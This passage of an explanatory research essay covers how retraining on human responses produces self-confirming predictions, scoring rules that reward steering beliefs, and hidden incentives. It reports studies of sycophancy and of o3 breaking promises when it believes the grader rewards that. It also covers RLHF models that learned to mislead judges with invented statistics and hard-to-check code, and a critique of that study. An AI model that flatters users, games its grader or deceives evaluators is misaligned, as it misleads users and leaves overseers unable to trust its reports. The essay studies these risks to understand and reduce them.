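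The model's prediction then changes at random from round to round. With 100 labels a round and a prediction near 0.5, sampling error alone typically moves the average label by about five percentage points. The next model starts from the new average, so later rounds don't tend to correct the error. The prediction drifts until it reaches 0 or 1 by chance, and then it stays there.

Real responses are unlikely to follow a straight line. Suppose the model answers yes or no, with h the probability of a yes, and that careful users ask it three times and believe whichever answer they get at least twice. The share who accept the claim is then

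h²(3 − 2h)

In the retraining loop, this precaution strengthens whatever tendency the model already has, because the three answers are not independent evidence.

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 | 0.972 | 0.998 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.002 |

The loop has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. Near 0.5, a one-point change in the prediction moves the average label by 1.5 points, so small departures grow. Near 0 and 1, the label hardly moves, so the model's prediction stays there. If two developers' first models predict slightly above and slightly below 0.5, retraining would drive one prediction to 1 and the other to 0, and each developer could cite unanimous labels as support.

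An old result from economics shows that, under certain conditions, loops like this have a point where the forecast matches the outcome it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any influential forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true, as long as the outcome doesn't jump suddenly when the forecast changes. If you plot the outcome against the forecast on a square, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. This argument proves that at least one such forecast exists, but it doesn't establish how many there are or whether retraining would find one. Any of them would satisfy a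 forecaster who only wants to be right about what people will do. But a forecast of what people will say after reading it doesn't tell anyone whether the town hall burned down.

Some answers defeat themselves instead. For example, a warning that most people fall for a certain trick makes readers less likely to fall for it. In such cases β is negative, and as long as it stays above −1, the predictions swing above and below a final value by smaller and smaller amounts. With s at 0.6 and β at −0.5, they go from 0 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375 on their way to 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a sudden jump, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. No prediction can then come true, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The developer can see this problem in the labels, which contradict every new model, but gets no such warning when an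 answer is self-confirming.

### What regularization can recover

Hardt's main result concerns strong feedback, where ordinary retraining runs away. The setting is a video platform that predicts how many minutes people will watch each video and displays the promising ones more prominently, which increases their watch time. The remedy is a form of regularization, an extra penalty in training, that discourages large predictions. The model minimizes its squared error plus δh², where the developer chooses the strength δ. The update becomes

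h(next) = (s + βh) / (1 + δ)

which converges whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and settles at s / (1 + δ − β).

Suppose three videos have stable signals of 3, 2 and 1 minutes, and β is 1.5 for all of them. Without the penalty, the prediction for the first rises from 3 to 7.5 to 14.25 minutes and keeps growing. With δ at 1, the three predictions settle at 6, 4 and 2 minutes. Each is twice its stable signal, so the ranking and proportions are right. Hardt calls this recovering the direction of the stable signal. A platform that only needs to rank its videos could instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This works for any strength of positive feedback, but stronger feedback makes it slower. If clicks depend nine times as much on the model's ranking as on quality, one measure of the remaining error shrinks by at least 10% a round, so it falls to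 a tenth of its initial value within 22 rounds.

This result is surprising, and reassuring for a platform that ranks videos. It assumes that the response is linear and that each round has enough labels to remove chance. The guarantee that the ranking survives exactly also assumes that β is the same for every item. The penalty still helps when β differs. With δ at 1, the predictions for the claims about the town hall and the tunnel settle at 0.143 and 0.045 instead of both reaching 0.5, which restores most of the original four-to-one ratio. However, the predictions are no longer estimates of anything. Someone who asks whether the town hall burned down wants a probability, and 0.143 is neither the share of people who believe it did nor the chance that it did.

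Ordinary RLHF penalties do not have the same effect. In the linear loop, a penalty like the one in Asghari and colleagues' method, which keeps the model close to its recent versions, slows the change in predictions but leaves the fixed point at s / (1 − β). This is because the penalty is zero once the model stops changing. Hardt's penalty works because it pulls the model towards the same place in every round.

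The stable signal can also contain mistakes. Hardt's examples are things like the quality of a video, which a platform would want to recover, but a mistake that people make regardless of the model is just as stable. Suppose 30% of people believe, without any influence from the model, the false claim that the colour red enrages bulls, and 10% believe some true but obscure fact about cattle. If β is 0.6 for both, the loop settles at 0.75 for the false claim and 0.25 for the true one. Regularization would keep the false claim ranked above the true one. In Christiano's example, the judges who regularly overlook a certain kind of blackmail would go on overlooking it in every round, so the method would recover their mistake too.

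### When people count their own opinions twice

In Hardt's formula, the stable signal has the same weight in every round. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which its weight shrinks. In every round, each person in a group makes a new measurement of some quantity, which is noisy but right on average. They report their overall beliefs to an AI, which combines them and sends the result back. Each person then treats the AI's view as independent evidence, although it already contains their own, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI learns from these updated beliefs, and everyone becomes more confident than the measurements justify.

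The outcome depends on the number of people, how far the AI trusts each person (λ₁) and how far each person trusts the AI (λ₂). If

number of people × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the group is certain to converge on a false value. If the product is below 1, it converges on the true one. With 100 people, it is enough for the AI and the people to trust each other a little more than a tenth as much as they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues add that this does not make the outcome inevitable in very large groups, because people tend to give each member's opinion less weight as a group grows.

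The people in this model keep receiving accurate evidence. Above the threshold, however, the confidence that circulates between them and the AI grows exponentially, while their own measurements add only a fixed amount of evidence each round. New measurements soon make almost no difference, and the effects of chance in the first few rounds become permanent. The model assumes that people never notice the AI is repeating them. People who check facts elsewhere, or an AI with other sources, would pull the group back towards the truth, but Qiu and colleagues leave open how strongly.

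They also looked for signs of such a loop in about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models, recorded over a year on a site that offered free access. If new versions learn from users and then influence them, the variety of ideas in users' messages should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. This happened at all three version changes they could examine on the main measure, which covered concepts related to morality, politics and religion. But over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers tracked the most active users individually, all six measures indicated a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

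Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, which seems right. They could not rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time, and they don't know whether OpenAI trained on these conversations. A fall in variety also doesn't show that people came to believe something false, since they may have found fewer topics on which the chatbot was useful.

### Mixing in data from outside the loop

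Data that the model has not influenced weaken the feedback. In the example of users who ask three times and believe the majority, suppose 40% of the labels now come from people the model has not influenced, and 80% of them accept the claim. The update becomes 0.32 + 0.6 × h²(3 − 2h). A model that starts at 0.4 now climbs through 0.53, 0.65 and 0.75 and settles at about 0.90, instead of falling to 0. A model that starts at 0.6 settles at the same value. The feedback in this example is never stronger than 1.5, so once more than a third of the labels come from uninfluenced people, there is only one fixed point and the first model's starting value no longer affects where the loop settles. With 40% of the labels from such people, the loop still inflates acceptance from 80% to about 90%.

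Hardt calculates what happens to language models that learn partly from text written by their predecessors. If each training set combines the last model's text with fresh text from a fixed source, the gap between the model's word probabilities and the source's is multiplied each round by the model's share of the training set. In theory, then, even a little fresh text is enough to close the gap over time. With 10% fresh text, the gap falls to a tenth of its size after 22 rounds. If each training set also keeps all the old text, the gap shrinks much more slowly, roughly as the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1, so reducing it to a tenth could take on the order of ten billion rounds.

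These calculations assume that nobody selects among the model's outputs. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add selection and also let people's tastes change. In each round, the model generates several candidates and a user picks one. The user is more likely to pick candidates they like. The developer trains the next model on the chosen candidates, mixed with reference data from a fixed outside source. The user's taste then moves a little towards the average of what the new model produces.

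Without reference data, training leaves the model unchanged only if everything it still produces appeals equally to the user. This happens, for example, when the model produces a single type of output and the user has come to want exactly that. Wei and colleagues prove that any type with distinct features can take over in this way, which they call lock-in, if it has a large enough head start in both the model's output and the user's taste. The result resembles the loop with fixed points at 0 and 1, but with one possible ending for each type of output.

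In the main experiment, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures a round, and a formula simulating the user selected 5,000 of them for training. The pictures fell into ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and frogs. When the simulated user initially favored only airplanes, their share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate instead when it favored only cats. In a similar experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the share of sports stories among its news texts passed 90% within ten rounds.

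These experiments used a simulated user whose taste hardly changed. Each round moved it 1% of the way towards the model's output, or at most 18% over 20 rounds. The user preferred airplanes from the start and kept choosing them, so airplanes took over almost entirely through repeated selection. When Wei and colleagues raised the rate to 30%, airplanes took over more slowly, because the user's taste first drifted towards the mixture of pictures the model was still producing. The experiments are therefore good evidence that selection compounds a preference over many rounds, but much weaker evidence about people and models changing each other.

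Reference data changed the outcome as the theory predicts. With 90% of each training set drawn evenly from real pictures of all ten classes, the classes stayed close to equal whether the user began by liking airplanes or cats. With 50%, airplanes levelled off at about half the output. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough reference data leaves a single equilibrium, which every starting point reaches, but their proof requires far more than the experiments used. Even if users chose almost at random, more than five-sixths of the training data would have to be reference data. For users as selective as the simulated ones, fewer than one training item in ten billion could come from the model. The bound covers the worst conceivable case. The experiments suggest that much less reference data is enough in practice, but nobody has worked out how much.

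A single equilibrium also gives whoever chooses the reference data considerable influence. Wei and colleagues use this to protect rare outputs. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, and assumed that pictures of these cost more to collect. An even mixture of all ten classes failed when it made up half of the training data, but succeeded at 80%, at a cost of 65,600 units. A mixture designed for the purpose, almost entirely from the four protected classes, succeeded when it made up only a third of the training data, and cost about 44,000 units.

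GPT-2 followed its reference data less closely. Even when it trained only on an equal mixture of four news topics, it still produced some topics more often than others, and Wei and colleagues had to allow for this when they designed its mixture. For questions of fact, the reference data would have to be correct as well as independent of the model. People who have never used the model may still believe that red enrages bulls, and mixing in their labels would pull the model towards that belief.

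## Whether training rewards steering what people believe

Retraining can lead a model to a self-confirming answer even if no training step rewarded it for changing anyone's mind. Which answer it reaches depends on its starting point and on chance. A different kind of training would compare the results of many possible answers, including their effects on people, and keep whichever scored best. That model would end up with the answer for which influencing people raises the score most.

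### Drifting to a fixed point and choosing one

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

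f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The announced and actual probabilities agree at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points.

Suppose the newspaper keeps retraining the AI, so that each new forecast equals the actual probability that the last one produced. If the first forecast is 0.5, the next is 0.476, and later forecasts fall towards 0.1. If the first is 0.7, the next is 0.718, and later forecasts rise towards 0.9. The first forecast alone determines whether the town ends up calm or panicking, and nobody has compared the two outcomes.

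Now suppose the newspaper could try every possible forecast, measure the average squared error that each produces, and keep the best. At a fixed point p, the average error is p(1 − p), all of it from the randomness of the outcome. That is 0.09 at 0.1, 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.09 at 0.9, so forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally well. But a forecast of 1 has the lowest error of all, 0.054, because it produces a run 94.6% of the time. The newspaper would therefore announce that a run was certain.

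### Scoring rules when forecasts have influence

A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both examples. Honest reporting is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Most work on scoring rules assumes it doesn't, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption back to McCarthy in 1956.

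Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can fail without it. For any fixed point that leaves some doubt about the outcome, they construct a way for the world to respond to forecasts so that this is the only fixed point, but a different forecast scores better. This can happen even if the outcome always moves by less than the forecast does.

The claim about the town hall fire is such a case. Its only fixed point, where the estimate matches the share of readers who accept the claim, is 0.5. The average squared error there is 0.25, higher than for any other estimate. If the estimate is 0, 20% of readers accept the claim, and if it is 1, 80% do. The error is 0.20 in both cases.

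The problem is also common. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the world's response is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that rule some outcome out completely. This is because a small misreport lowers the score very little, while the change it causes in the outcome's probability can raise the score much more. Suppose the fixed point is 0.7 and β is 0.6. Raising the forecast to 0.71 raises the actual probability to 0.706. The misreport adds 0.004², or 0.000016, to the average squared error, but the outcome becomes more predictable, which cuts the error by about 0.0024.

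Large misreports can also improve the score. If there are two outcomes, forecasts are scored by squared error, and an outcome's probability changes linearly with the forecast, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by up to half the slope of the line. When the probability moves half as much as the forecast, that is 25 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random ways in which the probabilities of five outcomes could respond to a forecast. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.10, on a scale that runs up to about 1.4.

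For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth. But such a rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained with it might predict well near two-thirds and badly near one half. If there are several fixed points, the forecaster still gains by choosing the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Chan constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this, but only for yes-or-no questions and particular forms of influence.

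Penalties on large predictions, such as Hardt's, don't solve this problem. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a scoring rule with such a penalty is no longer proper, so it rewards misreporting even when the forecast has no influence.

Their preferred remedy is to adjust the forecast while treating the outcome as given, then repeat. Under suitable conditions this leads to a fixed point, and the forecaster has no incentive to prefer one fixed point to another. Ordinary retraining works roughly this way, so it avoids deliberate steering. But the newspaper that starts with a forecast of 0.7 still ends up with a 90% chance of a bank run.

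### What earns credit within a round

In supervised learning, the training program compares the model's predictions with verdicts that people have already given. Suppose half of the verdicts on a claim are yes. A prediction of 0.9 might have persuaded many more people to say yes, but the people who gave these verdicts never saw it, so it fits their verdicts worse than a prediction of 0.5 does.

In reinforcement learning on acceptance, the judge reads the very answer that is being scored, so the score includes any change of mind that the answer caused. The library example shows what is being compared. Suppose that judges who have not read the story about extended hours, and judges who have, would accept the two possible answers at these rates:

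| Answer | Judges who have not read the story | Judges who have read it |
|---|---|---|
| "Five o'clock" (true) | 60% | 20% |
| "Eight o'clock, since the spring" (false) | 30% | 85% |

A model scores 60% if it truthfully answers "five" to a judge who hasn't read the story, and 85% if it falsely answers "eight" and tells the judge the story along with the answer. Reinforcement learning compares these two scores, so it favours the lie, even though a judge who hadn't read the story would prefer the truth by two to one.

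Removing that credit would not stop drift. Suppose the same judge rated both answers without being influenced by either, but some judges had read the story in an earlier round. If a share u of them had, the true answer would score 0.6 − 0.4u and the false one 0.3 + 0.55u, so the false answer would score higher once u exceeded about 32%. Training would then reward the false answer because of earlier persuasion, even though nothing in the current round rewards the model for persuading anyone.

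Using a reward model doesn't remove the credit either, since an accurate one gives the story about extended hours a high score. The answering model then gets credit for an answer that would persuade people, even though no people judge it during this part of training.

How quickly a persuasive falsehood spreads depends on how often the model already produces it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. If a fraction π of answers show some behaviour, and their relative scores average Ā, each batch of training changes the behaviour's log-weight by

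Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe, and a higher log-weight makes the behaviour more common. With the same advantage, the log-weight of a trick that appears in 20% of answers therefore grows twenty times as fast as that of one that appears in 1%. In the report, starting frequency and advantage together predicted how behaviour changed during training better than starting frequency alone. A false answer that gets a high reward may stay rare in a short training run because the model rarely produces it.

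### Gains that arrive in later rounds

Ordinary RLHF scores a model only on the judge's verdict on the current conversation. It can therefore reward the model for persuading today's judge without rewarding it for making next month's judges easier to satisfy. A model scored over many rounds of retraining could be rewarded for both.

Suppose half of the people accept a claim, and after each round the share who accept it moves halfway towards the model's latest prediction. A model that predicts 0.5 is exactly right about the average, but each person's answer is still a coin toss, so its average squared error stays at 0.25. If the model could move people to 0.9 and predict 0.9, the error would be only 0.09. To get there it has to predict 0.9 before it is true:

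| Round | Share who accept | Error when predicting 0.9 | Total so far | Total if it always predicts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 1.17 | 1.50 |

Steering people makes the total error larger over three rounds or fewer, but smaller over four or more. Moving people down to 0.1 would reduce the error by exactly as much, because the score depends on how predictable people are, not on whether the claim is true. Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on safe designs for question-answering AI, has warned that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad, and an accuracy score does not limit the harm. In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), people argue about whether a machine built only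 to make good predictions would start steering people.

Whether training would lead a model to steer what people believe depends on how the training assigns credit. A crude method could use only the error from the current round, leaving the model unchanged if the error was low and replacing all its parameters with random ones if it was high. A model that goes many rounds without being replaced probably has some way of keeping its error low in every round, and making people predictable is one way. So the method can select for steering even though it never adds up scores across rounds.

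Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, uses only the error on the current batch. It calculates how that error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves them all in the direction that reduces it. In the first round of the table, the prediction is 0.9 and the labels average 0.5, so gradient descent would lower the prediction. The calculation doesn't include the reduction in error from the fourth round onwards.

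That argument concerns what the updates push towards, but a trained model may also do things that the updates merely failed to remove. Suppose reinforcement learning has taught a model to plan several messages ahead in a conversation. The developer's software records where the conversation ends, but the model may keep planning past that point, especially if the same user comes back the next day. Gradient descent should shorten the model's planning horizon when steering later conversations means scoring lower in the current one, as it does in the table. But training doesn't discourage planning further ahead if doing so never lowers the score.

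Models that only predict text might also steer events by mistake. Suppose a model is predicting the next sentence of a local newsletter, which might announce a new bridge. An announcement would lead to months of articles about construction, and such articles are rare in the newsletters the model was trained on. The model should predict that they are likely if the bridge goes ahead. If it confuses cause and effect, it might instead treat the announcement as unlikely because its consequences would be unusual. If people act on the model's predictions, this error pushes events towards outcomes that are common in its training data. People make the same error when they reject a claim because it would mean they'd all lose their jobs, so it would be surprising if a model never did. But this argument doesn't show how often the error would happen or how much harm it would do.

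### Population-based training and hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners exploit their influence on their own future data in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the score, and revealed to the learner if the learner would tend to acquire that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. Developers may rely on an incentive staying hidden without knowing it exists.

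One test for supervised learning has the learner predict two random targets. Both are zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second target, the first is no longer random in the next step, which makes that step easier. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error in the current step. Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never made it.

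Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%, and randomly changes settings such as how fast they learn. With large populations, the learners often made the false prediction. Only the way of choosing which learners to keep had changed; the error formula and the gradient updates were the same.

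In a second test, a reinforcement learning agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Cooperating lowered the agent's score by half a point in the current step and raised it by a full point in the next. The designers wanted an agent that maximized only its current reward, so it should always have betrayed. The basic learner did, but population-based training again produced a good deal of cooperation.

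Some cooperation appeared even when selection was based on a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it is receiving the benefit when learners are compared. They found the same misattribution without a population in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. Although they had set it to ignore future rewards completely, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs shown in the paper. The agent mostly repeated its last move, so its estimates credited cooperation with rewards that came from its previous cooperation.

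Chatbot developers could create a similar problem without meaning to. Suppose a company gives two versions of a model to separate groups of users for three months and keeps the one with higher approval in the third month. One version may win because it answers better, or because its answers in the first two months made its users easier to please. The comparison rewards both, even if every update to each version used only the current conversation.

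Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article made a user more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. With population-based training, the recommender learned to predict clicks sooner and more accurately, but the simulated users' interests also changed faster and further. The effect appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. At lower accuracy, population-based training caused less change than the ordinary method.

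The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner inherits the effects of its actions. This cut the unwanted behaviour to near-normal levels in both simple tests, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation. The company with two chatbots could swap their users every week, but the results give little reason to expect this to be enough.

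### Models that learn to please their grader

All of these learners were small, and none had any concept of a score. A large language model may have been trained on many descriptions of how developers train models like it, and it could learn to infer what the grader rewards and then produce it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model can score well without being guided by such beliefs, just as it can write a persuasive answer without planning to persuade.

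Like Christiano's instrumental policy, reward-seeking is hard to detect, because it produces the intended behaviour whenever the grader rewards that behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore took two copies of the same model and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, and the other's swapped these preferences. The researchers used training documents because a model might disbelieve the same claims in its instructions or recognize a test. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

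The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

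The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. The 9% result is striking because it suggests that the model's honesty had come to depend on whether it thought honesty would score well. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

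The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a course project on a single family of models, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning produces the effect.

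Task variety is one possible explanation. Suppose a training run makes 1,000 updates. If they all concern one task, a trick that works only on that task can be reinforced by every update. If they are spread over 100 tasks, each such trick is reinforced by about ten, while a habit of asking what the grader wants could be reinforced by all 1,000. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it starts out very rare, though the rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They tested it on real training runs, so it could help replace arguments from toy models with measurements.

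These experiments do not show a model steering what people believe. Most of the graders were automated, and breaking a promise to get a higher score from such a grader does not change anyone's beliefs. The risk is that a reward-seeking model graded by a person might work out that persuading the person earns reward, without having to find each trick by trial and error.

Such a model need not care about later rounds. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high score only in the current episode, which would give it a reason to mislead the current judge but not to influence later ones. Højmark and colleagues also consider models that seek approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to their parameters. These models could have a reason to cultivate agreeable judges over many rounds of retraining. Højmark and colleagues' test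 does not distinguish between the two kinds of model, since both do whatever they believe the grader rewards.

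## Experiments on models trained for human approval

Researchers have also studied models that learned from the approval of people, or of software playing the part of people.

### What the judges rewarded

Early studies looked at sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it than when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, one model's accuracy fell by 27%.

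All five chatbots had learned from human judgements, so Sharma and colleagues examined what the judges had rewarded. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of Anthropic's comparisons and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted which answer the judge had preferred 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and judges also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

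Optimizing for these preferences had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score from the reward model used to train Claude 2. This made the tested model less likely to adopt a user's suggested answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model began to repeat users' mistakes and give biased feedback more often. It was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed too.

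The last experiment used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In that example, the false answer agrees with the user and claims that photographs show a white sun only because NASA's cameras have special filters. Claude 2's reward model scored such false answers higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

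These false answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had told a model to write them and kept the best of 4,096 attempts at each. The experiment is good evidence that judges sometimes believe convincing false answers, but it doesn't establish that training would produce them.

### Judges who accept more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks to test whether models would learn to write convincing falsehoods without being asked to. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 word fragments by choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. A judge with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 judges were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and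 a judge had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own test cases. These ten judges were students with programming experience. Judges on both tasks earned more for correct decisions and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and had first learned their task by imitation. Wen and colleagues then trained them with reinforcement learning. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers to questions of this kind and the other on general preferences that visitors expressed on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because judges in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

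| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers that judges accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

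The models' accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. On the reading task with the task-specific reward, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

The judges' comments suggest how this happened. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. In one answer, it invented economic statistics about free access to academic journals, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges look for first. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the judge spotted its error. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the judge wrote.

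Carelessness does not explain the result. In each case, between 71% and 90% of the judges made more mistakes with the trained model, and judges who evaluated programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's (558 seconds on average, against 540). When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate, and judges' acceptance of their wrong answers rose much less.

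The researchers then tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The new probe did little better than guessing, so methods that detect deliberately trained deception may not reliably detect deception that training produces by accident.

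### Faults in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work. When they reran the reading experiment, their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the model from before reinforcement learning, which the original team had released, chose B 88.5% of the time.

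They then found that the training software had cut each story off after at most 482 word fragments, although the model could handle 4,096. GPT-4o, which they used to check the examples, judged that 86–88% of them no longer included enough of the story to settle the question. A model that answered the other 13% or so correctly and guessed the rest would be right about 57% of the time. The original model's accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

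The model usually could not work out the true answer, so training mostly compared persuasive guesses with less persuasive ones, which changes what the experiment tested.

Chandna and colleagues corrected the version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the answering model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts (Llama 3.1), and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% in their main account, or from 36% to 70% in the training curves in their appendix. The reward also rose.

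As a check, they removed the full stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the stories were responsible for most of the improvement. But unlike in the original experiment, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing stories therefore can't fully explain the original fall, which must also have depended on the older model or on how it produced its answers. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to missing information, which this check doesn't support.

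They also had no human judges. The model was right 72% of the time, but nobody has measured whether people would find its wrong answers more convincing than before training. The corrected experiment casts doubt on the claim that training made the model more persuasive instead of more accurate, but it doesn't settle whether training can do both.

The programming experiment has milder problems. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that judges found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment or the version of the reading experiment that used the task-specific reward, although the missing story affected that version too.

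The original authors replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information because real judges don't have time to check a long article. They added that many companies' training software also cuts off long texts, and they stood by their description of the deception as unintended. Their point about judges is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the answering model couldn't read the story. A company that wanted a model to answer questions about a document would normally let the model read it. The paper also didn't mention either restriction, so readers had no reason to suspect that the setup was unusual.

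Chandna and colleagues share the underlying worry. They think it is clear that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that this experiment shows how much it happens when developers train models in the ordinary way on the verdicts of paid judges.

### Training on simulated users

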